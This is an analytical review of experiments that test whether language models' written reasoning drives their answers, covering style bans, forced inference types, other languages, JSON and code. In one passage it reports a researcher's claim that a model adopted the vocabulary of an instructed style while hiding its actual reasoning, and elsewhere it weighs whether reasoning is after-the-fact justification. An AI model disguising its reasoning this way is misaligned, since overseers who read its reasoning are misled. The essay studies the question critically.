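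Van Deventer and colleagues trace many failures to the start of the reasoning. Without a style instruction, two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, began with "Okay" with a probability of more than 99%. Some instructions, such as those to write in capitals or number each sentence, require a different opening. These instructions made suitable openings more likely, but the combined probability of all suitable openings was still below 0.25% on average. On four tasks of this kind, around 98% of the failed responses broke the rule with their first token, so the length of the reasoning can explain very little of the failure on these tasks.

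If the opening is a habit, blocking it should improve compliance. Van Deventer and colleagues prevented the two models from starting with "Okay" or "Alright" and let them continue freely. The average compliance score over eight instructions rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo-3.1-32B. When the prompt also included an example of compliant reasoning, the scores reached 49.0% and 37.4%. Blocking two words can't have taught the models to write in new forms, so they must already have been able to follow the instructions in many of these cases. Nishimura-Gasparian's result supports the same conclusion, since further training on only 240 examples raised average compliance with CoT-Control's instructions from 2.9% to 8.8% across four open models.

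These experiments show that models can write in the required style, but not that they can reason well in it. More than 90% of the questions in the word-blocking experiment came from two multiple-choice sets on common sense and school science. A model might use the required style on these questions without needing much of what it wrote to answer them, yet be unable to solve a hard problem in that style.

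Models may also fail to adopt a style because they need their usual reasoning to solve the problem. One CoT-Control instruction tells the model to put "meow" between the words of its reasoning. In Nishimura-Gasparian's example, the original GPT-OSS-120B considered doing this but never started. The version with extra training complied, but its text contained no coherent reasoning. On a problem that requires written reasoning, a model would do better to ignore such an instruction. The same need could explain why models use banned words. When Van Deventer and colleagues began the reasoning with text that already complied, compliance improved substantially on many addition and style tasks, but comparatively little when the task was to omit a word. A compliant opening can't help much if the banned word is a natural part of solving the problem.

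If models need to reason in their usual style, their accuracy should fall as they comply more with a different one. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of compliant reasoning, which raised its compliance from 11% to 27% while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Longer training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on different problems, rather than to compliance itself. Testing the trained model without a style rule would help to separate these explanations. If its accuracy were still 68%, the training would have caused the fall rather than the style. Nishimura-Gasparian found that similar training had mixed effects on accuracy, so greater compliance doesn't always lower it.

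Low compliance is therefore weak evidence that models need their usual reasoning, because habit can explain much of it. A better approach is to break the habit first, for example by blocking the usual opening, and then measure how much of the gain from reasoning the model keeps. If it keeps most of the gain, it didn't need the usual form on those problems. A loss could still come from the difficulty of writing in an unsuitable style.

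### Missing words and restyled answers

A model can obey a word ban in its chain of thought and still use the idea behind the word. Nishimura-Gasparian describes a physics problem about the Heisenberg uncertainty principle in which the instruction banned the word "uncertainty". GPT-OSS-20B complied by never naming the principle. A model can apply the principle without naming it, so a correct answer here wouldn't show that the model could solve the problem without using the principle in its reasoning.

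Stricter scoring helps only a little. CoT-Control also penalises synonyms of the banned word, a penalty that Nishimura-Gasparian removed. Even with the penalty, a model can describe the idea in a phrase that isn't on the list of synonyms, or write the relevant equation. Researchers could test whether the idea is gone by showing a second model the reasoning without the question and asking which principles the reasoning uses.

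A word ban can also make compliance look worse than it is. Some models discuss their instructions in their reasoning, and those in the Qwen3.5 and Kimi families did so very often in Nishimura-Gasparian's tests. A model that writes "I must avoid the word *uncertainty*" has broken the rule, even if it then solves the problem without using the word again. Researchers testing whether a model can solve the problem without that word should count these mentions separately.

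The other difficulty arises when researchers ask for the styled reasoning in the model's visible reply. Models comply far more often there, and researchers can always read the reply, whereas developers don't always show the chain of thought. Kwon and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because, as of October 2025, outside users couldn't get these models' reasoning through the developers' APIs.

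A reasoning model writes its reply after its chain of thought. If it has to show its working for 47 × 86 in rhyme, it can first work out in ordinary notation that 3,760 + 282 = 4,042, then turn the calculation into a couplet. Its accuracy would probably be close to the free-reasoning baseline, and its retained gain close to 100%, even if it could not have done the multiplication in verse. The test would then measure how well the model can restyle an existing solution.

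Researchers can avoid this by switching off the separate chain of thought, if the model allows it, or by using a model that doesn't have one. The model then writes its reasoning only in the reply, where an unsuitable style can obstruct it. But the result may not hold when a model uses the long chains of thought that reinforcement learning has trained it to write.

Asking a model to try again after it breaks a style rule can create the same problem. Kwon and colleagues told models when they had broken a rule, showed them their previous reasoning, and asked them to answer again. Compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy also improved, although the models were not told whether their first answers were right. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning may have helped, since it often contained partly successful attempts. An unsuitable-style test that counted these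 second attempts would credit the new style with work the model had already done in its usual one.

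## Experiments that impose the wrong kind of inference

When researchers instruct a model to use the wrong kind of inference, they are telling it not to take the steps that would normally solve the problem. Tan and colleagues designed their experiment to test how far people can control a model's reasoning in this way, not whether the reasoning produces the answer. But they also drew conclusions about whether it does, and published enough figures for others to check those conclusions.

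### Deduction, induction and abduction

If a museum insures all its paintings and the portrait in room 4 is one of them, it follows by deduction that the portrait is insured. Someone who sees a sequence begin 3, 7, 11, 15 may infer by induction that each number is 4 more than the last. Someone whose colleague arrives with a wet umbrella may infer by abduction that it's raining, since that would best explain the umbrella. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of research on how language models reason, calls inductive and abductive conclusions defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them.

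Many problems need more than one kind of inference. To predict the number after 15 in a sequence, a person infers the rule by induction, then applies it by deduction to get 19. This makes it harder to decide what kind of reasoning a piece of text contains.

### The experiment

Tan and colleagues used four sets of questions, with about 100 questions in most of them:

- **FOLIO** gives a list of premises and asks whether a claim follows from them, which calls for deduction.
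- **SPR** asks for the next number in a sequence, which calls for induction.
- **αNLI** gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two events more plausibly happened in between, which calls for abduction.
- **RECV** asks whether evidence supports real claims from Wikipedia and Twitter. Human annotators had marked each question as needing either deduction or abduction.

They tested eight models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller and a larger model from each of the open Olmo, Qwen and Llama families. Each question came with an instruction to use one of the three kinds of inference, so one instruction in three suited the problem. The deduction prompt described the model as a logician with a general rule and some observations, and instructed it to derive "a logically certain conclusion". The abduction prompt called for "the most probable and simplest hypothesis" to explain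 the observations. All three prompts called for detailed reasoning and an answer between special tags.

GPT-5.1 then classified each piece of reasoning by the kind of inference it used, and Gemini did the same for GPT-5.1's own responses. If a response mixed several kinds, only the dominant one counted. To check the judges, human annotators labelled 360 responses. GPT-5.1 agreed with them 89% of the time and Gemini 88%, though Gemini often mistook abduction for induction.

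The responses fell into four categories, depending on whether the reasoning suited the problem and whether it matched the instruction. In 43.5% of responses, the model used the suitable kind of inference against its instructions. In 18.6%, it obeyed and used an unsuitable kind. In 5.7%, it disobeyed and also used an unsuitable kind. In the remaining 32.2%, the instruction suited the problem and the model followed it.

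The 18.6% understates how often models obeyed an unsuitable instruction, because it is a share of all cases, including the third in which the instruction suited the problem. Models obeyed 18.6 / 66.7, or about 28%, of the unsuitable instructions. Excluding responses that neither obeyed nor used the suitable kind of inference raises this to 18.6 / (18.6 + 43.5), or 30%. The instructions did have an effect, since models used the suitable kind of inference in about 97% of cases when told to, and in about 65% when told to use another.

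Obedience also varied between models. GPT-5.1 used suitable reasoning in 88.1% of all its responses, and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.2%. The Qwen models used suitable reasoning more often and obeyed less often when they could think before replying.

Tan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the open models. The classifiers identified the instructed kind of inference almost perfectly, even when the response didn't follow the instruction, so the models had still encoded it. It was harder to predict from this activity whether a model would comply.

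### Borrowed vocabulary

In one FOLIO question, the larger Llama model was told to use abduction to decide whether Montana is home to the city of Missoula. The model wrote that it would apply abductive reasoning to find the most probable and simplest hypothesis. It then cited a premise that lists Missoula among Montana's cities and concluded that the claim was true. This is deduction despite the vocabulary, and the judge correctly labelled it as such.

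Tan and colleagues think the model knew that abduction was inappropriate and chose to hide its real reasoning. But the model would have produced the same text if it had repeated phrases from its prompt, as models often do, and then solved the problem in its usual way.

Either way, a model that uses the vocabulary of the required style without reasoning in that style only appears to comply, and this can make written reasoning seem irrelevant to the answer when it in fact produces it. A program that searched for phrases such as "most probable" would count the Missoula response as abduction, although the model reasoned by deduction throughout. Since the answer was right, the model would seem to have stayed accurate while reasoning in an unsuitable style.

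A judge that reads for meaning catches many of these cases, but a small error rate can matter when few responses follow the instruction. Suppose 10 of 100 responses follow an unsuitable instruction, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of the other 90 as following it. About 14 or 15 responses are then counted, and nearly a third of them contain ordinary reasoning. If ordinary reasoning is more accurate, these errors would make unsuitable reasoning look less harmful than it is.

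### Accuracy and the problem of sorting

Tan and colleagues found that models were more accurate when their reasoning suited the problem, whether or not it matched the instruction. They report an advantage of 20 to 40 percentage points on FOLIO and less than 20 on RECV, but their full FOLIO results range from about 7 points for the smaller Olmo model to about 46 for Gemini. Those results include no figure for GPT-5.1 when its reasoning followed an unsuitable instruction.

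Unsuitable reasoning may not account for this difference in accuracy. The researchers chose only the instructions, and each model's behaviour determined which category a response fell into, so the problems on which a model obeyed may differ from those on which it didn't. If a model keeps to its usual method when it can see the solution, and follows the instruction when it can't, its obedient responses will be less accurate even if the instruction does no harm.

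The Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial from the 1960s and 1970s, shows how large such differences can be. Murray and Hernán (2018) recount in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* that, among men given a placebo, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher for those who took it reliably than for those who didn't. The pills were inert, so the men who took them reliably were probably healthier or more careful in other ways. Adjusting for differences measured before and during the trial reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

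This kind of sorting can distort a result in any direction and by any amount, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but sorting people by what they do afterwards can make the groups different again. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had sorted or adjusted their data by something the experiment could have affected.

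On number sequences, Qwen3-8B probably obeyed unsuitable instructions mostly when it would have got the answer wrong anyway. When told to use deduction or abduction, it was right 37.7% of the time if it obeyed and 69.4% if it used induction, the suitable style, instead. Its overall scores were 60.7% when told to use deduction and 61.0% when told to use abduction, so it must have obeyed in roughly a quarter of cases. If obeying had caused the gap of over 30 points, it should have lowered these overall scores by about 8 points, but they were slightly higher than the 58.0% the model scored when told to use induction.

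Sorting responses by compliance also complicates the results on confidence. Tan and colleagues asked six open models whether their own answers were true or false and recorded the probability they gave to "true". For correct answers, the average was 0.71 when the response was compliant and 0.69 when it wasn't. For incorrect answers, the averages were 0.57 and 0.48. Tan and colleagues take the lower confidence in noncompliant responses as a sign that models internally detect the conflict between instruction and problem. But across the whole experiment, about 63% of compliant responses came from cases where the instruction suited the problem, so there was no conflict to detect. A fairer comparison would use only instructions that conflicted with the problem. Even then, the problems on which models complied might differ from those on which they didn't.

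### Comparing the instructions instead

Comparing average accuracy under suitable and unsuitable instructions avoids sorting. Every question was asked with each of the three instructions, so both groups contain the same questions, and any difference in average accuracy must come from the instructions or from chance. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, because it compares patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

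The appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper reports accuracy by instruction. It also has a column labelled "direct", which appears to be a no-reasoning baseline. These are the averages over the models:

| Questions | Direct | Suitable instruction | Unsuitable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (deduction) | 65.1% | 73.6% | 69.2% |
| SPR (induction) | 53.1% | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| αNLI (abduction), without Olmo | 77.9% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

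On FOLIO, an unsuitable instruction lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, far less than the gaps between categories. On SPR, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with an unsuitable instruction. More than half of that increase came from the larger Olmo model, which scored 81.0% when told to use deduction and 57.0% when told to use induction. With so few questions, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

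The αNLI row leaves out both Olmo models because some of their scores were too low to reflect their reasoning. The smaller one scored 25.3% when told to use deduction, although guessing between two options would give 50%. It probably failed to put many answers between the required tags. The other six models gained little from reasoning on αNLI, so an unsuitable instruction had almost no gain to remove. The same was true of RECV, where the eight models averaged 77.9% in the direct condition and between 76.6% and 80.2% with the three instructions. This could explain the small gaps between categories on RECV.

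These comparisons measure the effect of giving an instruction. If most models disobey, this is smaller than the effect of following it. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial of vitamin A for infants in Indonesia with a similar problem. A fifth of the children who should have received the vitamin never did, because the distribution system didn't reach them. Assigning children to receive it reduced deaths by about 40%, but the estimated reduction among those who would take it if assigned to was more than 70%. Statisticians call the second figure the complier average causal effect.

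For an instruction about reasoning, the simplest estimate is

**effect of following = (accuracy with suitable instruction − accuracy with unsuitable instruction) / (share using suitable inference with suitable instruction − share using it with unsuitable instruction)**

The numerator for FOLIO is 4.4 points. The share of responses using suitable inference fell from about 97% to 65% over the whole experiment, or by 31 percentage points. If it fell by the same amount on FOLIO, the estimated average loss on responses in which the instruction changed the kind of inference is 4.4 / 0.31, or about 14 points. This is below the 20 to 40 points that the categories suggest, but it would be higher if models followed the instruction less often on FOLIO than elsewhere.

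The formula assumes, probably wrongly, that the instruction affects accuracy only by changing the kind of inference. Following any awkward instruction may lower accuracy, and these instructions could also mislead the model. The deduction prompt states that the model has a general rule, which is false for an αNLI story. On FOLIO, a claim can be true, false or left open by the premises, and a model told to look for the most probable hypothesis may answer "true" when the premises leave the matter open. That answer would be wrong because the model applied a different standard, even if it could have taken every deductive step. Testing a harmless instruction of similar difficulty would help to measure the effect of awkwardness, but it wouldn't correct for the change of standard.

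The estimate is also unstable when instructions change few responses, because the denominator is then close to zero. In a simulation study of medical trials, *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025), this kind of estimate was sometimes so extreme that the researchers also reported results without the extreme values. GPT-5.1 rarely adopts an unsuitable kind of inference, so testing it this way would require far more questions.

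Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, used the same approach to study how the length of reasoning affects accuracy. Seven models answered questions at one of five randomly assigned reasoning lengths. On questions with no settled answer, such as ethical dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events, assignment to longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points. When Bogdan analysed the same responses by the number of steps the models actually wrote, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy. Using the assigned length to correct this estimate restored the negative effect, but one further check reversed it again.

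### Forcing compliance from inside the model

Researchers can also try to make models obey by changing their internal activity, a technique called steering. Tan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to the same question, one compliant and one not, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They then added this difference to four of the middle layers of the smaller Olmo model as it answered αNLI questions, which raised compliance by up to 29%.

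Because the researchers set the strength of the steering, they could compare accuracy at different strengths without sorting responses. With the abductive instruction, which suited these questions, accuracy fell as the steering became stronger, apparently because the model didn't put its answer between the tags. With the other two instructions, accuracy fell at first and then rose. Steering the model away from compliance improved accuracy with all three instructions and made it more likely to answer without reasoning. These results don't show that unsuitable reasoning simply lowers accuracy.

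Better reasoning may explain little of that improvement. The model scored 60.0% in the direct condition, compared with 57.3%, 48.0% and 25.3% with the three instructions. If long reasoning made it omit the tags, any change that made it answer directly would raise its score. Counting missing answers separately from wrong ones would show whether this happened.

### Does stable accuracy show that the reasoning is decorative?

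In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Tan and colleagues argued that models that stayed accurate under conflicting reasoning must rely on internal memory. In the May revision, they leave this claim out of the abstract but make a narrower argument about Gemini 3 Flash. Outside FOLIO, Gemini was about as accurate when it followed an unsuitable instruction as when it didn't. On number sequences, for example, it was right 90.2% of the time when it followed the instruction and 90.1% when it used induction instead. Tan and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely on internal heuristics and write its reasoning mainly as a justification afterwards.

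The direct column gives this argument some support. Gemini scored 89.3% on number sequences in the direct condition and between 89.3% and 90.3% with the three instructions. If "direct" means that it wrote no reasoning, it didn't need visible reasoning to solve these problems. However, the appendix gives the prompts for the three kinds of inference but not the direct prompt. If the direct prompt only omitted the instruction about inference, models could still have reasoned before they answered, and the column would be closer to a free-reasoning baseline. On SPR, Qwen3-8B scored about 20 points lower in the direct condition than with any of the three instructions, and on FOLIO it scored 17 to 21 points lower. This suggests that Qwen3-8B, at least, wasn't reasoning freely.

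Even a true no-reasoning baseline might not have stopped Gemini from reasoning in text. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 Flash reasons before it responds and uses the highest thinking level by default. Even the lowest level doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. Tan and colleagues don't report which level they used. Gemini could have inferred the rule for a sequence in its hidden chain of thought, then written an abductive explanation in its visible response. That explanation wouldn't have produced the answer, but the answer would still have come from written reasoning rather than from memory or internal heuristics.

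A response that solves a number sequence by "deduction" may still contain the induction it needs. If it states that the numbers rise by 4 and spends most of its length applying that rule, the judge could reasonably call it deductive, because only the dominant kind of inference counts. The model would then have kept its accuracy because its response still included the inductive step.

Gemini's accuracy was stable except on FOLIO, where it scored 88.0% in the direct condition and 88.5% when told to use deduction, but 79.5% when told to use induction and 83.3% when told to use abduction. These figures don't depend on sorting, so the unsuitable instructions do seem to have lowered its accuracy. Gemini may not need visible reasoning for these problems, but writing bad reasoning may lead it to wrong answers. It's also possible that reading the instruction changes its answer before it writes anything.

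GPT-5.1's results are easier to interpret because OpenAI sets its reasoning effort to "none" by default. Unless Tan and colleagues changed this setting, all its written reasoning was in the visible reply. On number sequences it scored 68.7% in the direct condition and between 66.3% and 70.3% with the three instructions, which suggests that writing out its reasoning didn't help on those problems. On FOLIO its score rose from 70.6% in the direct condition to 76.7% with the deductive instruction, but it scored only 70.4% with the inductive instruction and 71.1% with the abductive one. Almost the whole gain disappeared, as we would expect if the written reasoning produced the answer, but the scores would look the same if using an unsuitable style lowered accuracy by about 6 points for some other reason.

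## Experiments that restrict words, language or data format

Restricting a model's words, language or data format limits how it can write down its steps, but not what kind of inference it can use. Compliance is also usually easier to check, because a program can recognize Thai more reliably than a judge can tell deduction from abduction.

### Rhyme, short words, numbers and emojis

A one-week training-course project came close to a deliberate test of unsuitable styles. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or in numbers alone. They tested the models on arithmetic problems and on MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. They applied the numbers-only rule only to MorehopQA, since numbers are a natural way to reason about arithmetic. They scored each restriction by how much of the accuracy gain from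 free reasoning it kept, with 0% meaning accuracy without written reasoning and 100% meaning accuracy with free reasoning.

Reasoning in rhyme, in short words or with a small vocabulary was more accurate than answering immediately. The two models differed widely in how much of the gain from ordinary reasoning they kept, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Reasoning in numbers alone seemed no more accurate than answering immediately. Numbers can't easily record names, so the rule may have blocked steps the models needed. But the researchers also noticed that models often gave an intermediate number as their answer, so some of the failure may have come from picking the wrong number at the end.

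When part of a chain of thought broke the rule, the researchers removed that part and kept the rest. They acknowledge that this probably disrupted the text the model had to continue from, which would lower accuracy. Removing text could also make a style look better than it is. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 in ordinary notation, then writes a couplet that contains the answer, 4,042. Removing the notation leaves only the couplet, although the model didn't work out the answer in rhyme.

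The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by blocking forbidden tokens as the model wrote. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reason only in emojis about GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Emoji reasoning again beat no reasoning. Blocking all other tokens gave almost the same result as just asking for emojis, so the occasional ordinary word probably hadn't been producing the gain. However, the reported gain comes from results that still include responses the researchers couldn't separate into reasoning and answer, so it may depend on which responses they count.

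The researchers doubt that the emojis carried useful information. If the emojis had, many chains of thought should have made sense as descriptions of the problem, and those should have led to correct answers more often. They found only a few that made sense. They also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using more emojis when its answer was correct. They hoped it would learn to represent five apples with five apple emojis, but it repeated long strings of emojis from the example in its prompt. The training result is weaker evidence, because the reward didn't depend on whether the emojis meant anything and the problems were easy, so the model had little reason to invent a code.

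The researchers' best guess is that writing in an unusual style hurts performance because it uses computation the model could otherwise spend on solving the problem, but that the extra tokens still help regardless of their meaning. Experiments in which meaningless tokens improved recent models' performance support the second part.

A simpler explanation for most of the styles is that the models still wrote the useful steps. A model can express the steps of a calculation in rhyme, short words or a small vocabulary, and the evidence against meaningful content comes only from emojis. The researchers also suggest that a model may do better when told to reason than when told to answer immediately, even if it writes the same amount. Hidden reasoning could also have contributed if it was on when the models wrote in a restricted style. The week-long project couldn't separate these explanations, but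 it does show that models can keep part of the benefit of reasoning in some very awkward styles. Models lose accuracy when they reason in obscure encodings, even ones they can translate.

### Reasoning without "to be"

E-Prime is English without any form of the verb "to be". In an earlier study, Jehu-Appiah found that E-Prime improved models' causal reasoning by 14.1 percentage points and their answers to ethical dilemmas by 15.5, but made them worse at classification. The proposed explanation was that losing the verb forced models to reason more explicitly. A model that can't write "the cause is X" has to describe how X brings about the effect. But the study compared E-Prime only with unrestricted reasoning, so any rule might have had the same effect.

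The follow-up added the ban on filler words, 20 in all, as a control. Jehu-Appiah gave six models 130 questions on seven kinds of reasoning, from syllogisms to maths. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the same companies. Each was due to answer every question four times under each of five conditions, or 15,600 times in total. These were the average scores:

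| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rule | 83.0% |
| No forms of "to be" (E-Prime) | 86.7% |
| More detailed prompt, no banned words | 87.2% |
| No forms of "to have" | 88.0% |
| No filler words | 89.0% |

Banning irrelevant words helped more than banning "to be", so the improvement wasn't specific to that verb. Jehu-Appiah had also predicted how E-Prime would affect each kind of question, and two of the seven predictions were clearly wrong. Classification was expected to suffer because it consists of judgements like "a whale is a mammal", but accuracy rose from 91.5% to 96.2%. Analogies were expected to improve, but accuracy fell from 79.7% to 73.2%. E-Prime also didn't consistently help different models with the same kinds of question. The correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.005.

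Jehu-Appiah now thinks that any vocabulary rule can help by pushing a model away from its most fluent phrasing. On this account, banning "to be" helps less than banning "very" because having to rebuild whole sentences offsets some of the benefit. Jehu-Appiah proposed this explanation after seeing the results, as a hypothesis to test.

The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Jehu-Appiah writes that all six did better with restrictions, but in compliant responses, GPT-4o-mini fell from 84.0% with no rule to 82.7% without filler words and 79.3% in E-Prime. GPT-4o fell from 88.9% to 83.3% in E-Prime but rose to 90.3% without filler words.

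Another weakness of the E-Prime average is that it covers only the questions on which models followed the E-Prime rule at the first attempt. Models that broke the rule got a second try, but the main analysis left those cases out, which removed 1,231 of 2,700 responses. Including the second attempts gives an average of about 86.4%, so leaving them out doesn't seem to have created the improvement, although getting a second attempt is itself an advantage.

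E-Prime appears to improve accuracy when compared with no rule, but it lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and by 7 points in GPT-4o, when compared with the filler ban, which serves as the control. Some of that loss could come from obstructed reasoning, and some from the effort of rewriting sentences. The study didn't test the models without reasoning, so it can't show what share of the benefit of reasoning either ban removed.

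### Reasoning in another language

Any language can express the steps of a maths problem, so if accuracy falls after a change of language, the model most likely reasons less well in the new one.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted users to be able to read a model's reasoning in their own language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, they tested six open reasoning models on 370 questions, each in 11 languages. The questions came from AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students; GPQA, a set of very hard science questions; and MGSM, a set of school-level word problems.

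Telling the models which language to think in often failed. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 almost always thought in English when asked to think in French, and mostly in Chinese or English when asked to think in Japanese. Qi, Chen and colleagues then began the model's chain of thought with a sentence in the requested language, saying it would think in that language. On AIME, this raised the share of responses in the right language from 46.3% to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%.

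The 8.5-point fall in accuracy probably understates the effect of switching languages, because almost half the responses were already in the right language. Dividing the fall by the rise in compliance, as with the instructions about inference, gives 8.5 / 0.516, or an average of about 16 points among the responses that switched. This assumes that the opening sentence affected accuracy only by changing the language.

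Qi, Chen and colleagues report that accuracy fell most on the harder questions. This might suggest that the models needed their usual language more when the problems were harder. But on the easy questions the models mostly used the requested language already, so the opening sentence had less to change. The same calculation for Skywork-OR1-32B, another model in the study, gives almost the same loss at every level of difficulty:

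| Questions | Responses in the requested language | Accuracy | Estimated loss per response that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 24 points |
| GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 22 points |
| MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% | 23 points |

Reasoning in a less familiar language seems to hurt this model's performance generally, not mainly on hard problems. The MGSM estimate is the least certain, because few responses switched and those that did may have been in the languages the model handled worst. Estimates for the other models vary much more. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compliance on MGSM rose by less than 5 points, too little for a useful estimate.

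Next, Qi, Chen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a smaller DeepSeek model on 100 maths solutions that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The Thai training raised the share of AIME responses in Thai from 29.1% to 99.6%, but accuracy fell from 18.6% to 4.6%. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only to 8.0%, so the training got the model to use Thai without enabling it to reason well in the language.

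The Telugu results suggest that the training itself also lowered accuracy. On MGSM, the model already reasoned in Telugu 94.6% of the time when asked, and it answered 31.7% of the questions correctly. After training on 100 examples, it used Telugu 99.6% of the time but answered only 5.5% correctly. Such a small change in language use can't explain a fall of 26 points. The training may have taught the model to imitate long, imperfectly translated solutions, or to write so much that it reached the limit of about 16,400 tokens. Whatever the cause, the accuracy of these trained models isn't a good measure of how much the language itself lowers accuracy.

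Forcing a model to reason in a particular language can even raise accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the same kind of opening sentence on eight open models, using general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the opening sentence raised the share of reasoning sentences written in Bengali from 1% to 91%, and accuracy on the Bengali questions rose from 51% to 62%. The model also improved in Hindi and Spanish but did slightly worse in German and Yoruba.

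Small models often did far worse. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 26% on the Yoruba questions when it mostly ignored the instruction and 8% when the opening sentence made it reason in Yoruba. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 8% must often be failing to give a usable answer, perhaps because it repeats itself or never finishes. Zhao and colleagues also found that answers in languages other than English depended more on the written reasoning, and that larger models depended on it less. Small models may therefore lose more because they write the language badly and also rely more on what they write.

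### JSON and other data formats

Companies often need a model's output in JSON so that other software can use it. In 2024, Tam, Wu and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring JSON could greatly reduce accuracy on reasoning problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% of GSM8K problems right when replying in ordinary text and 74.7% when told to reply in JSON. When the prompt also specified which fields the JSON should contain, its score fell to 49.3%.

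Some of the losses in that study had little to do with reasoning in JSON. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered without reasoning first. Claude 3 Haiku scored only 23.4% on GSM8K with specified fields, but about 60% of its JSON responses to those problems contained errors that made them unparseable. Tam and colleagues found that models kept nearly all their accuracy when they solved the problem in ordinary language and then converted the solution to JSON.

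Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tried to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer, more demanding prompt. One prompt simply told models to think step by step. Another required a long JSON response with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of each step. A third requested the same information in ordinary prose. On the hardest problems in a set of competition maths, the average scores over three runs were:

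| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that following a format uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, so weaker models reason less while strong models have enough capacity for both. On easy school-level problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points in any of the models.

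Haiku lost accuracy in JSON mostly because of a limit on response length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it ran out of room on 49% of its JSON responses, and 45 of the 49 unfinished responses were wrong. If the marking program found no final answer, it graded the last number in the response, which could be an intermediate result. With 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy in JSON rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its usual score. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and extra room raised its score only from 34% to 36%, so its loss must have another cause.

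The amount of structure mattered more than JSON itself. GPT-4o scored 56.3% when it reasoned freely, 58.7% with a JSON format that had a single field for reasoning, and 42.3% with the detailed JSON format. When the format allowed only an answer, it scored 17.0%. Fan concludes that the answer-only format suppressed its reasoning, so this score can serve as a no-reasoning baseline. Measured from that baseline, detailed JSON retained 64% of the gain from free reasoning, (42.3 − 17.0) / (56.3 − 17.0), and the single-field format retained slightly over 100%. The same estimate isn't possible for Haiku, which scored 89.7% with the answer-only format and so probably wrote out its working anyway.

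Fan also examined 81 problems that models solved with free reasoning but got wrong in detailed JSON. Haiku left out part of the reasoning in 20 of its 35 failures, and GPT-4o made arithmetic errors in 12 of its 21. These gaps and errors accompanied wrong answers, which suggests that the answers depended on the written reasoning, but they don't show why the reasoning got worse.

The claim that strong models are unaffected is less secure. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes this to a change in how the model was served, because Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Even if that's right, Sonnet's tolerance for detailed JSON was fragile, since the change affected only that condition. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME, but with 133 problems the difference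 could be due to chance. When Opus could think at length before it replied, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

Fan cites another 2026 analysis that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 cases. This result is consistent with the small changes on easy problems. A researcher who tested only easy problems could conclude that format never matters.

### Code as notation and code that runs

Programming code suits problems like sorting a list better than problems like a family argument. Models often do better on the first kind when they write code, but usually a computer also runs that code for them. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. Six models attempted 1,113 problems, including arithmetic and route-finding, in three ways: reasoning in ordinary language, writing a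 program and working out its output themselves, and writing a program that a computer then ran.

Accuracy was 17.2% when the model reasoned in ordinary language, 17.4% when it worked through its own code, and 48.8% when a computer ran the same code. Switching from ordinary language to code made no measurable difference by itself, and nearly all the benefit came from having the computer run the code. In 33.1% of cases, the model wrote a program that gave the right answer when the computer ran it, but reached a wrong answer when it worked through the program itself. In only 1.6% of cases was the model right and the computer's result wrong.

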